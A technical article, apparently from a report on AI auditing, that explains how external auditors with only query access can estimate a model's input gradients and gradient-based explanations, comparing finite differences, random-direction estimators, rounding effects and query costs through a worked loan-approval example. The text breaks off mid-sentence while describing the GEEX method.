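# How much gradient-level insight external auditors can recover with only query access

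## Gradients, explanations and the access an auditor may have

A gradient-based explanation accounts for one decision of an AI model by measuring how fast the model's output changes as each part of the input changes. The parts are pixels in an image classifier and facts about the applicant in a credit model. Software normally computes these rates from inside the model by backpropagation. It runs the model on the input, then works backwards through the layers of computation, and a single backward pass gives the rate for every part of the input.

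External auditors, people outside the developing company who test a system for bias, danger or breaches of law, can rarely run that backward pass. Most have only query, or black-box, access: they choose inputs and read outputs but see nothing in between. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Auditors want more access, and companies resist on grounds of trade secrecy and privacy. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes this dispute as unresolved. Part of it is technical and concerns how much of a model's gradient an auditor can work out from queries alone, what resources that takes, and how close the result comes to the true gradient.

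### A gradient in numbers

Take a model that decides loan applications from two features, yearly income x₁ and existing debt x₂, both in thousands of dollars. It first computes a raw score,

z = 0.05 x₁ − 0.10 x₂ − 1,

and then converts the score into a probability of approval with the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.

Ana earns $40,000 and owes $10,000. Her raw score is 0 and her probability of approval is 0.5. With an income of $41,000 the probability would be 0.5125, and with a debt of $11,000 it would be 0.475. So the probability rises by about 0.0125 per thousand dollars of income and falls by about 0.025 per thousand dollars of debt. The pair (0.0125, −0.025) is the input gradient of the approval probability at Ana's application.

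Strictly, the gradient is the limit of such ratios as the change shrinks towards zero. The ratio at a small, nonzero change is a finite difference, which only estimates the gradient. An auditor with query access can compute this estimate for this model from three queries: Ana's real application, a copy with slightly more income and a copy with slightly more debt.

Each rate depends on the units of its feature. If the model took income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the income rate would be a thousand times smaller with no change in lending policy. Comparing rates between features therefore means little until their units are comparable.

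### Inputs, activations and parameters

Ana's probability also depends on numbers that she never supplied. The raw score z is an activation, meaning an internal value of the model. At her application, the probability rises by 0.25 per unit of z, and this rate is an activation gradient. The weights 0.05 and −0.10 and the constant −1 are the model's parameters. The parameter gradient includes the rate for the income weight, which is 0.25 × 40 = 10, so moving that weight from 0.05 to 0.051 would raise Ana's probability by about 0.01. By the chain rule, multiplying 0.25 (probability per unit of score) by 0.05 (score per unit of income) gives the input gradient for income, 0.0125.

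The input gradient shows an auditor which features sway a particular decision, for instance whether a lender's model reacts to a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. It also shows how to change an input to make the model fail. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) rate attacks guided by this gradient as much more effective than unguided search for vision systems.

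The activation gradient shows which internal values a decision depends on. If an internal value tracks an applicant's sex, even though no input field lists it, the activation gradient at that value measures how strongly approval responds to that value. For larger models, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient-based probes as one way for evaluators to look for internal representations of lying or honesty.

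Developers use the parameter gradient to train the model. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure, in which software computes the gradient of the loss (a measure of the model's error) over a small batch of examples, averages it, multiplies it by a step size and subtracts the result from the weights. An auditor who can do the same can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) and see whether a harmful ability that the developer suppressed comes back. Parameter gradients also underlie common methods for tracing a behaviour to particular training examples. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists these methods among the analyses open to an investigator who holds the weights and the training data.

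The input gradient is the natural target for an auditor with only query access because a network's input-output behaviour determines it completely, at least where the auditor can vary the input smoothly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) observes that computing the gradient through the network's intermediate steps gives the same answer as ignoring them. Two networks that return the same output for every input therefore have the same input gradients, even if they are built differently.

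A language model's input text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, because it consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and researchers take the gradient with respect to those numbers. Casper and colleagues count embeddings as internal information, so by their definition, what researchers call the input gradient of a language model is taken with respect to something inside the model.

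### From gradients to explanations

An attribution assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The simplest gradient-based attribution is the saliency map of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They started from a linear model, in which the score of a class is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Writing S(x) for the score that the network gives the class in question on image x, the saliency map is

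M(x) = |∂S(x)/∂x|,

one value per pixel. For colour images they kept the largest value among a pixel's three colour channels.

Raw maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate over tiny distances. They followed one pixel's derivatives along a short line from an image to a copy that no person could tell apart from it. The network classified every image on the way correctly, yet the derivatives swung widely. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

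M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

A σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked well, and the maps hardly changed beyond about 50 copies. Smilkov and colleagues inspected the maps for 200 images by eye and found SmoothGrad's consistently more coherent, but they had no ground truth to compare them with, and a more coherent map is not necessarily more faithful. When M is the signed gradient, without the absolute value, the average approximates the smoothed gradient, which is the mean of the gradient over a neighbourhood of x. In a network whose derivatives fluctuate like this, the smoothed gradient can be quite different from the gradient at x.

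Averaging over a small neighbourhood does not fix saturation, which is a more basic defect. Ben applies for the same loan with an income of 160 and a debt of 10. His raw score is 6 and his probability of approval is 0.9975. Income decided the outcome, since with no income and the same debt his probability would have been 0.12. Yet the gradient with respect to income at his application is 0.00012, about a hundredth of Ana's, because the sigmoid curve is almost flat at that height. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2024), which introduces the query-only method GEEX, illustrates the problem with a sigmoid of a single variable. The gradient goes to zero as the variable grows, even though nothing else affects the output.

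Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at x = 2 is exactly zero. Better measurement wouldn't help, because zero is the correct value. An auditor with access to the weights would get the same useless number.

Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled in each feature:

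IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With the approval probability as the output and zero income and zero debt as the baseline, the formula attributes +0.833 to Ben's income and −0.104 to his debt. These add up to 0.729, the difference between his probability of 0.998 and the baseline's 0.269. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds for any differentiable model. The attributions depend on the baseline. If Ana's application is the baseline instead, debt gets zero because she and Ben owe the same amount.

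In practice, a sum replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the line usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. The method is still used on recent language models. In *GRAINS*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) apply it to the difference in log-probability between a preferred and a dispreferred answer, with as few as 5 points, to find the tokens that drive bad outputs. They chose it over the plain gradient because of saturation, in which the gradient can shrink when a model is confident, even for a token that determines the answer. They worked on models with public weights, where each point requires only a backward pass.

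All of these explanations are functions of the input gradient at one or more points. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the real gradient in the formula with an estimated one. This makes it possible to compute any gradient-based map without the weights, but errors in the estimate carry over to the map.

### Levels of access

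Most later writing on audits follows the levels of access set out by Casper and colleagues. At the lowest level, the auditor can only query the model. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as embeddings or activations. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. Their scheme also includes "outside-the-box" access to information about development, such as training data, source code, internal test results and deployment details. This information supplies no gradients, but it helps an auditor decide what to test.

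Casper and colleagues also describe what they call de facto white-box access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets the auditor run any analysis on them through an interface. The auditor could then obtain exact gradients without being able to copy the model.

Researchers use the word "grey-box" differently. Charnock and colleagues apply it to access to log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that a language model gives to tokens) and to fine-tuning on the auditor's own data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun apply it to an investigator who has logs, prompts and records of tool use but cannot see inside the model. Goyal and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by dividing access into levels, starting with the output alone, followed by raw scores or log-probabilities, the last hidden layer, and then earlier layers one at a time.

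Research on attacks uses yet another definition of black-box access. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) counts a model as a black box even when each query returns a full list of probabilities. This convention is more practical for gradient recovery, because the estimate depends on which numbers the model returns, whatever the access is called. An auditor who gets probabilities from ordinary queries has a fairly generous form of query access.

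### What a query returns

Jagielski and colleagues rank a classifier's possible outputs by how much they reveal. The list below runs from most to least informative, with text added at the bottom for language models.

- A raw score, or logit, for every class. In the loan model this is z, and it does not saturate: another thousand dollars of income adds 0.05 for Ben just as it does for Ana.
- A probability for every class. The function that turns many raw scores into probabilities, softmax, discards any amount common to all of them, so probabilities reveal the differences between raw scores but not the score of any one class. With only two outcomes, as in the loan model, the auditor can undo the conversion: z = ln(p / (1 − p)), given enough decimal places.
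- Probabilities for the top few classes or tokens. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) documents an interface of this type, which returned log-probabilities for a limited number of the likeliest tokens at each position. If a small change to the input pushes the token of interest off the list, its value disappears.
- A label alone. If the lender approves everyone above 0.5, Ben's reply stays "approved" until his income falls below 40. Every small change gives a finite difference of zero, and the auditor has to go looking for the point where the label flips.
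- Text alone. There is no number to differentiate, so the auditor must first construct one, for example a measure of how far the meaning of the answer has moved. Zhang and colleagues treat the choice of such a target as an open problem.

Whether an explanation uses raw scores or probabilities also affects what it explains. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores to generate images representing a class, because a class's probability can rise when only the other classes' scores fall. The gradient of a probability mixes evidence for the class with evidence against the others, and an auditor who sees only probabilities cannot fully separate them when there are more than two classes.

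The other difficulty is the number of queries. Three were enough for the loan model, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Changing them one at a time takes 150,529 queries for a single gradient, and integrated gradients with 20 points takes about three million. Casper and colleagues argue that query access is insufficient for audits, partly because many query-based attacks inefficiently estimate gradients that white-box access would supply trivially. Whether that inefficiency makes an audit impractical depends on the accuracy it needs and on the query budget, which is the number of queries the auditor can afford or the developer allows. Researchers usually measure accuracy by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the estimated gradient points in the same direction as the true one and 0 when the two are unrelated. We therefore need to know which gradients an auditor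 can recover from each kind of reply, how accurately, and with how many queries.

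## Estimating a gradient from queries: methods, query counts and noise

Close to any given point, a smooth function is nearly linear. If f(x) is the output score for input x, and an auditor changes the input by a small amount v, then

f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · v,

where ∇f(x) is the input gradient. The dot product multiplies each feature's rate by the change in that feature and adds up the results. One query at x and one at x + v therefore give one linear equation about the gradient, and a model with d features has d unknown rates. Zeroth-order estimators, the methods that work from output values alone, differ in how they change the input and in the arithmetic that turns the replies into a gradient.

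### One feature at a time

Forward differences extend the three queries of the loan example to any number of features:

gᵢ = (f(x + h eᵢ) − f(x)) / h, for i = 1, …, d.

Here eᵢ is a change of one unit in feature i alone, h is the step size and gᵢ is the estimated rate for feature i. All d ratios use the same query at x, so estimating the whole gradient takes d + 1 queries.

Central differences step both ways from x:

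gᵢ = (f(x + h eᵢ) − f(x − h eᵢ)) / 2h.

Central differences take 2d queries and are usually more accurate than forward differences, because curvature bends the function the same way on both sides of x and most of its effect cancels in the subtraction. For Ben, the loan applicant with an income of $160,000 and a debt of $10,000, we can compare the two estimates for income using a step of $1,000 and exact probabilities. The forward difference is 2.4 per cent too low, and the central difference is 0.04 per cent too high.

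| Input | Features (d) | Forward differences | Central differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan application | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 28 × 28 grey image | 784 | 785 | 1,568 |
| 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | 150,529 | 301,056 |
| 299 × 299 colour image | 268,203 | 268,204 | 536,406 |

At 100 queries a second, forward differences would take 8 seconds for the small grey image and about 45 minutes for the largest colour image. That is feasible for a single decision if the developer permits the traffic, but becomes a burden when the auditor wants gradients for thousands of decisions, or at many points along a path for each decision.

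### Any set of independent directions

The auditor need not change one feature at a time. Linear interpolation uses any d directions u₁, …, u_d, as long as none of them is a combination of the others. Put the directions into the rows of a matrix Q and the differences f(x + h uᵢ) − f(x) into a list F. The gradient estimate g is then the solution of

h Q g = F, or g = Q⁻¹F / h.

This again takes d + 1 queries. Suppose the auditor raises Ana's income and debt by $1,000 each, and her probability of approval falls by 0.0125. Raising her income and lowering her debt by the same amount increases it by 0.0375. Half the sum of the two changes is the income rate, 0.0125 per $1,000. Subtracting the second change from the first and halving the result gives the debt rate, −0.025 per $1,000.

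Interpolation helps when some features cannot sensibly change alone, such as a debt and the monthly payment on it, or when the auditor already has replies for similar inputs and wants to reuse them. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, showed that interpolation's error bound equals the forward-difference bound multiplied by the norm of Q⁻¹, which grows as the directions come closer to overlapping. The norm is 1 when the directions are orthonormal, meaning mutually perpendicular and of length 1.

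The auditor also has to solve the equations, which takes on the order of d³ operations for arbitrary directions. For a 224 × 224 colour image, that is about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, and the matrix Q has 23 billion entries. Orthonormal directions reduce the work to the order of d², and single-feature changes to the order of d.

### Random directions

All the methods so far need at least d + 1 queries for a complete answer. Random-direction estimators return a full list of d rates from any number of queries, which explains much of their appeal. The Gaussian version draws N directions u₁, …, u_N, each with d entries taken independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and computes

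g = (1/N) Σₖ [(f(x + σuₖ) − f(x)) / σ] uₖ.

The ratio in brackets estimates how steeply the output rises along uₖ, and the formula multiplies uₖ by that slope. For a linear function with gradient a, each term equals (a · uₖ)uₖ. The product of two different entries of uₖ averages to zero and the square of any one entry averages to one, so the terms average to a. The estimator takes N + 1 queries, or 2N in its central version, which takes steps of σuₖ in both directions.

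For a nonlinear function, the terms average to the smoothed gradient for normal noise of standard deviation σ. A larger σ moves the smoothed gradient further from the gradient at x.

A similar estimator draws its directions uniformly from the unit sphere and multiplies by d/N instead of 1/N. Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019) used it in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* to explain decisions such as loan refusals from class probabilities alone. They wanted a method that would also work on decision trees and random forests, whose output is piecewise constant. The true gradient is zero within each constant region, so any nonzero estimate describes a smoothed version of the model.

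### One query per noisy copy

Zhang and colleagues built their query-only saliency maps on the likelihood-ratio estimator, which drops the comparison with f(x). It adds random noise z to the input, queries each of n noisy copies once, and averages:

g = −(1/n) Σₖ f(x + zₖ) ∇ ln μ(zₖ),

where μ is the probability density of the noise. For normal noise with standard deviation σ this becomes

g = (1/(nσ²)) Σₖ f(x + zₖ) zₖ.

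The formula contains no derivative of f because integration by parts moves the derivative from the unknown model to the noise density, which the auditor chose and can differentiate analytically. Zhang and colleagues proved that the average over all possible noise is exactly the smoothed gradient, provided the output does not grow too fast for inputs far from x.

Writing z as σu turns this into the Gaussian estimator without the "− f(x)". Leaving that term out saves one query but adds a lot of variance, because every noisy copy now contributes the full output f(x) times a random vector, and these contributions cancel only slowly. Berahas and colleagues note that the variance grows without bound as σ approaches zero. For Ana's application with σ = $1,000, the likelihood-ratio estimator needs about 40,000 queries to bring the standard error of her debt rate down to a tenth of the rate's true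 value. With f(x) subtracted, it needs about 225, and forward differences need three.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the variance in another way. They add noise only inside a randomly placed rectangle, leave the rest of the image alone, and divide the average by q, the chance that the rectangle covers a given pixel:

g = (1/(nqσ²)) Σₖ f(x + Jₖ ⊙ zₖ) (Jₖ ⊙ zₖ),

where the mask Jₖ is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. They proved that the variance falls for every pixel as long as each pixel receives noise equally often. That condition is expensive. With rectangles covering a tenth of the image, it takes ten times as many queries to give each pixel the same number of noisy copies.

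### Accuracy and the number of features

How good is a random-direction estimate when N is much smaller than d? For a linear function and noiseless replies, a short calculation answers this. Each term (a · u)u of the Gaussian estimator has the right average, a, but its expected squared length is (d + 2)‖a‖², where ‖a‖ is the length of the gradient. The squared length of the average is only ‖a‖². The remaining (d + 1)‖a‖² is random error, and averaging N independent terms divides it by N:

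expected squared error = ((d + 1)/N) ‖a‖².

The expected squared length of the estimate g is the sum of signal and error, ‖a‖²(N + d + 1)/N. Its dot product with the true gradient is close to ‖a‖² once N is more than a few dozen. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths, so

cosine similarity ≈ √(N / (N + d + 1)).

For a 224 × 224 colour image, with d = 150,528, the formula gives a similarity of about 0.25 at 10,000 directions and 0.63 at 100,000. At 150,528 directions, enough for forward differences to recover the whole gradient, the Gaussian estimate reaches 0.71. Reaching 0.9 takes about 642,000 directions. Real networks are not linear, and Zhang and colleagues measured lower similarities than these at 10,000 noisy copies and above.

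More precise replies don't help here. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) considers an auditor who could measure the exact slope along a random direction, with no step-size error. Even then, the variance of a single-direction estimate is d − 1 times the squared length of the gradient.

Berahas and colleagues asked how many random directions are needed to keep the relative error, ‖g − ∇f‖ / ‖∇f‖, at most θ with probability at least 1 − δ. For large d, roughly 9d/(δθ²) Gaussian directions are enough. With θ = 1/2 and δ = 0.1, that is 360 directions per feature. This figure is pessimistic, which they attribute partly to the inequality used in the proof. Their lower bound is more informative. With fewer than (1 − 2√δ)(d + 1)/θ² directions, the estimator can miss the target with probability greater than δ, even on a linear function.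 For the same θ and δ, this is about 1.5 directions per feature. Random directions therefore need on the order of d samples to match finite differences, with a worse constant. Berahas and colleagues conclude that these estimators offer no theoretical or practical advantage in standard optimisation.

Their experiments agree with the theory. On a linear function of 32 features, 128 directions kept the relative error below one half in about half of 10,000 trials, which fits the typical error of 0.51 predicted by the formula above. They also compared the methods at 5,330 points on 69 standard test functions. Without noise, and with a very small step, forward differences kept the relative error below one half at 98.6 per cent of the points. Gaussian estimates did so at 7 per cent with one direction per feature, 52 per cent with four and 87 per cent with eight.

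A relative-error target is stricter than an explanation needs, because it also penalises errors in the gradient's length, while a saliency map depends only on the proportions between the gradient's components. A Gaussian estimate with N = d has a relative error of about 1, which is no better than an estimate of all zeros, but its cosine similarity to the true gradient is 0.71, so it still contains a fair amount of information about direction.

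Much of the loss comes from averaging the replies, which contain more information than the average keeps. Random directions overlap slightly, so their replies partly repeat one another, and averaging counts the repeated part more than once. Linear interpolation on the same d replies corrects for this and recovers a linear function's gradient exactly. *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (Berahas, Choromanski and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found perpendicular directions clearly better than Gaussian ones on reinforcement-learning tasks as well.

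The same correction works with fewer than d directions. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) proves that the best estimate from q measured slopes is the projection of the gradient onto the space that the q directions span. When the directions are random and orthonormal, the expected squared cosine similarity between this estimate and the true gradient is exactly q/d. The table shows approximate similarities for the 224 × 224 colour image.

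| Directions | Gaussian, averaged | Orthonormal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 150,528 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Perpendicular directions noticeably improve the estimate only when the number of queries approaches d. With far fewer queries, random directions barely overlap, so making them perpendicular changes little. An auditor with 1,000 queries and no other information will get a poor estimate of this gradient from either method.

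Other information can improve the estimate. Suppose the auditor has a guess at the direction, such as the gradient of a public model trained for the same task, and let D be the squared cosine similarity between the guess and the true gradient. Cheng and colleagues add the guess to the queried directions, at the cost of one more query, and obtain an expected squared similarity of

D + (q/(d − 1))(1 − D).

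This is never worse than q/d. With 10,000 random directions, adding a guess with similarity 0.5 raises the estimate's similarity from 0.26 to about 0.55. This gain is less useful for an audit than it looks, because about five-sixths of the estimate's squared length lies along the guess. The auditor would mostly be looking at the public model's gradient and could easily attribute the public model's properties to the audited model.

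No choice of queries avoids the dependence on d for a general linear function. Such a function has d unknown rates and an unknown constant, and each reply supplies one equation, so d replies leave at least one quantity undetermined. Exceptions require some prior knowledge of the gradient, for instance that most of its entries are close to zero. A related result concerns searches for the worst-case input, in which an auditor would follow gradients over many steps. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the worst case and up to logarithmic factors, minimising a convex function from exact values takes d times as many queries as minimising it from gradients. This holds even for algorithms that choose each query at random or in response to earlier replies. Neural networks are not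 convex, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but it rules out a general method that avoids the factor d.

### Step size and rounding

With exact replies, the auditor could make the step as small as the computer's arithmetic allows. Real replies contain errors, and dividing by a small step magnifies them. Berahas and colleagues assume that each reply is within ε of the true output and that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, so that L measures curvature. The error of forward differences is then at most

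√d (Lh/2 + 2ε/h).

As the step h increases, the curvature term grows and the noise term shrinks. The bound is smallest at h = 2√(ε/L), where the two terms are equal and the error is at most 2√(dLε). For central differences, the bound is √d (Mh²/6 + ε/h), where M is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes, and the best step is the cube root of 3ε/M.

Suppose the lender's API rounds probabilities to four decimals, so ε = 0.00005. Ana's true income rate is 0.0125 per thousand dollars. Forward differences on the rounded replies give these estimates:

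| Step in income | Rounded probability | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.5000 | 0 |
| $10 | 0.5001 | 0.0100 |
| $100 | 0.5012 | 0.0120 |
| $400 | 0.5050 | 0.0125 |
| $4,000 | 0.5498 | 0.01245 |
| $40,000 | 0.8808 | 0.0095 |

With a $1 step, rounding hides the change, and with a $40,000 step, the sigmoid's slope is far from its value at Ana's application. For this model L is at most 0.0012, so the formula gives a step of about $410 and guarantees an error of at most 0.0007. That is 2.5 per cent of the length of Ana's whole gradient, which is 0.028.

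The same guarantee is useless for Ben, whose gradient has a length of only 0.00028, less than half the permitted error. A step of $408 in his income gives an estimate of 0.000245, twice the true rate. In general, the bound guarantees a relative error of at most θ only where the gradient is at least 2√(dLε)/θ long. Rounding therefore causes the largest relative errors for confident decisions, because their gradients are small.

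In Ben's case, the auditor can avoid this problem by converting each rounded probability back to a raw score. The raw score in this model is a linear function of income, so a large step causes no curvature error. Lowering Ben's income by $40,000 changes the reply from 0.9975 to 0.9820, which correspond to scores of 5.989 and 3.999. The difference gives a rate of 0.0497 per thousand dollars, compared with the true rate of 0.05. A deep network's raw score is not linear, but the conversion is often worth trying when there are two classes.

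An auditor usually knows ε from the number of decimals but does not know L. The auditor can try several step sizes and look for a range where the estimate stays stable, as it does between $400 and $4,000 for Ana. Many image classifiers have no finite L because they use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The classifier's gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. For these classifiers, the bound holds only for steps that don't switch any unit.

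Repeating a query does not reduce rounding error, because the same input always rounds to the same number. Averaging repeated queries does help when the replies vary at random from call to call, as a language model's can.

In the tests by Berahas and colleagues, the choice of step mattered as much as the choice of method. When each function value had an error of up to 0.0001, forward differences met the half-error target at 59 per cent of the points with a step of 0.001, but at only 31 per cent with a step of 0.0001 and 12 per cent with a step of 0.1. With a step of 0.01, central differences met the target at 91 per cent of the points, and the central Gaussian estimator with eight directions per feature met it at 82 per cent, using eight times as many queries as central differences.

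On images, though, rounding gives random directions an advantage that these tests do not capture. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the gradient of a probability has length 1, and all 150,528 values in an image contribute equally to it. The probability then changes by about 0.0026 per unit change in any one value, so a single value has to change by 0.04, or ten of its 255 levels, to move the probability by the rounding unit of 0.0001. Changing every value at once by random amounts of that typical size moves the probability by about 0.04, nearly 400 times the rounding unit. The resulting estimate describes the average gradient over noisy versions of the image, as SmoothGrad does by design.

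### When the reply is only a label

When the API returns only a label, the auditor must first find an input on the decision boundary, where the label flips. Ben is approved and a copy of him with no income is refused, so the auditor can repeatedly halve the income range between them and locate the boundary to within a dollar in eighteen queries.

At the boundary, a small random change z produces "approved" if it raises the score and "refused" if it lowers it, so the label gives the sign of ∇f · z. *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (2020) recovers the direction of the gradient from these signs using one-bit compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing a list of numbers from yes-or-no answers. The length of the gradient stays unknown because doubling the gradient would not change any of the signs.

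A cruder estimator multiplies each random direction by +1 or −1 according to the label and takes the average. With Gaussian directions, its cosine similarity with the true gradient is approximately

√(N / (N + πd/2)).

Once the auditor has a point on the boundary, this estimator therefore needs only about 1.6 times as many queries as the Gaussian estimator with full numerical replies. For the 224 × 224 colour image, it reaches 0.20 at 10,000 queries and 0.55 at 100,000.

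This method lets the auditor measure the gradient only at the decision boundary, which may be far from the input whose decision is being audited. In the loan model, the gradient has the same direction at both points, because a thousand dollars of debt offsets two thousand of income for every application. But in a deep network, the features that matter at the boundary may differ from those that matter at the original input.

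Zhang and colleagues stay near the original input and instead convert the label into a number. They count the steps between the predicted class and the correct one in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Mistaking one breed of dog for another then gives a smaller number than mistaking a dog for a lorry. The count changes only when the label does, so the noise has to be strong enough to flip the label fairly often. For Ben, random noise of about $1,000 in each feature would almost never flip it. Because the distances come from WordNet and not from the model, the resulting map also partly reflects how lexicographers grouped the classes.

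### The cost of backpropagation

A developer, or an auditor with the weights, can avoid these trade-offs by using backpropagation, which has no step size and is exact except for rounding error. It also takes little computation, because the calculations for different features overlap heavily. In the loan model, the rates for income and debt both depend on the activation gradient at the raw score, which the software calculates only once. In a deep network, each layer similarly reuses the rates from the layer after it, so the amount of computation hardly depends on the number of input features.

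*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that computing the whole gradient of a single output takes less than 6 times as long as evaluating the function once, and typically 2 to 3 times as long. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a multiple of about 4 to 5. For neural networks, Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio* finds that a backward pass typically takes twice as many arithmetic operations as a forward pass, so the two together take three times as many as a forward pass alone. The main drawback of computing gradients this way is memory use, because the software has to keep the intermediate values from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

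Access to the internals reduces the computation needed for a gradient when software applies the chain rule backwards from the single output, using the intermediate values and the operations that connect them. Forward mode, which applies the chain rule from the input towards the output, also gives exact rates, but for one feature at a time, so its computation grows with d, as it does for finite differences. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, place the backward method within a broader pattern in the work of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, in which an algorithm overcomes the pessimistic limits of black-box theory by using the structure of the function.

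For an auditor with the weights, one exact gradient takes about as much computation as three queries, regardless of image size. Integrated gradients with 20 points take about as much as 60 queries.

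## Explanation methods that need only queries

Several popular explanation methods need only queries, and some of them estimate gradients. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The fitted model's coefficients are the attributions, so if its output rises by 0.012 for each extra thousand dollars of income, income's attribution is 0.012.

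### Linear fits and smoothed gradients

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a version of LIME for features that vary continuously, which they call C-LIME. It adds normal noise to the input to make the copies, counts all copies equally, and fits an ordinary linear regression. They proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad have the same expected output if both use the same noise. When the noise has standard deviation σ in every feature, the shared answer for feature i is

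cov(f(a), aᵢ) / σ²,

where a is a random noisy copy of the input and the covariance measures how far the output and feature i rise and fall together. C-LIME arrives at this ratio because the slope of a regression is a covariance divided by a variance. SmoothGrad arrives at it by the same integration by parts that underlies the likelihood-ratio estimator. So an auditor who runs C-LIME is estimating the smoothed gradient, which a developer would compute by averaging exact gradients.

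The auditor needs many more noisy copies than the developer does. Let τ be the permitted distance from the expected answer and δ the permitted chance of missing it. Agarwal and colleagues showed that SmoothGrad needs at most on the order of

(G/τ)² ln(d/δ)

copies, where G is the largest length the gradient can have. Their bound for C-LIME grows in proportion to d ln(d/δ) when everything else stays fixed. With δ = 0.05, moving from the two features of the loan model to the 150,528 values of a colour image multiplies the SmoothGrad bound by 4 and the C-LIME bound by about 300,000. The gap is so large because each of SmoothGrad's copies comes with a complete gradient of d numbers, and each of C-LIME's comes with a single output.

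Agarwal and colleagues tested both methods on synthetic data and on real data from fields such as finance and online shopping, and both converged much faster than the bounds imply. SmoothGrad still needed fewer copies than C-LIME. Less noise made both methods converge faster, although the C-LIME bound rises steeply as σ approaches zero. A likely reason is that the bound has to cover models that curve sharply, whereas most models are close to linear over a small neighbourhood, and d + 1 exact replies determine a linear function. If the replies were rounded, an auditor would lose this advantage by shrinking the noise too far.

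The same paper proves that the expected explanation cannot change abruptly between similar inputs. The largest possible change is proportional to the distance between the inputs and to G/σ, regardless of the number of features. If two nearly identical loan applicants get very different C-LIME explanations with a lot of noise, the auditor should suspect sampling error before concluding that the lender treats them differently.

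None of this applies directly to LIME as people usually run it on images and text, which switches features on and off instead of adding noise. Its fitted weights therefore describe the effect of removing features from the input. C-LIME, like linear interpolation, needs at least d + 1 queries for its equations to have a unique solution.

### GEEX

C-LIME with modest noise gives Ben's income almost no credit because of saturation. GEEX, Cai and Wunder's method, avoids this the same way integrated gradients does, by following a path from a baseline to the input. But GEEX estimates the gradients along the path from queries.

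The direct way to do this is to place s points on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, estimate the gradient at each point from n noisy copies, and average the estimates:

ξ = (x − x′) ⊙ (1/s) Σⱼ g(x′ + (j/s)(x − x′)).

Here ξ is the list of attributions, g is the likelihood-ratio estimate of the gradient and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. This takes n × s queries. An auditor with 5,000 queries could use 50 points with 100 noisy copies each, or 5 points with 1,000 each. Using more points follows the path more closely, while using more copies gives a better gradient estimate at each point. It is hard to know in advance which source of error matters more for a given model.

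Cai and Wunder avoid the choice by merging the two averages. Every query gets its own random position α on the path, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and its own random noise z:

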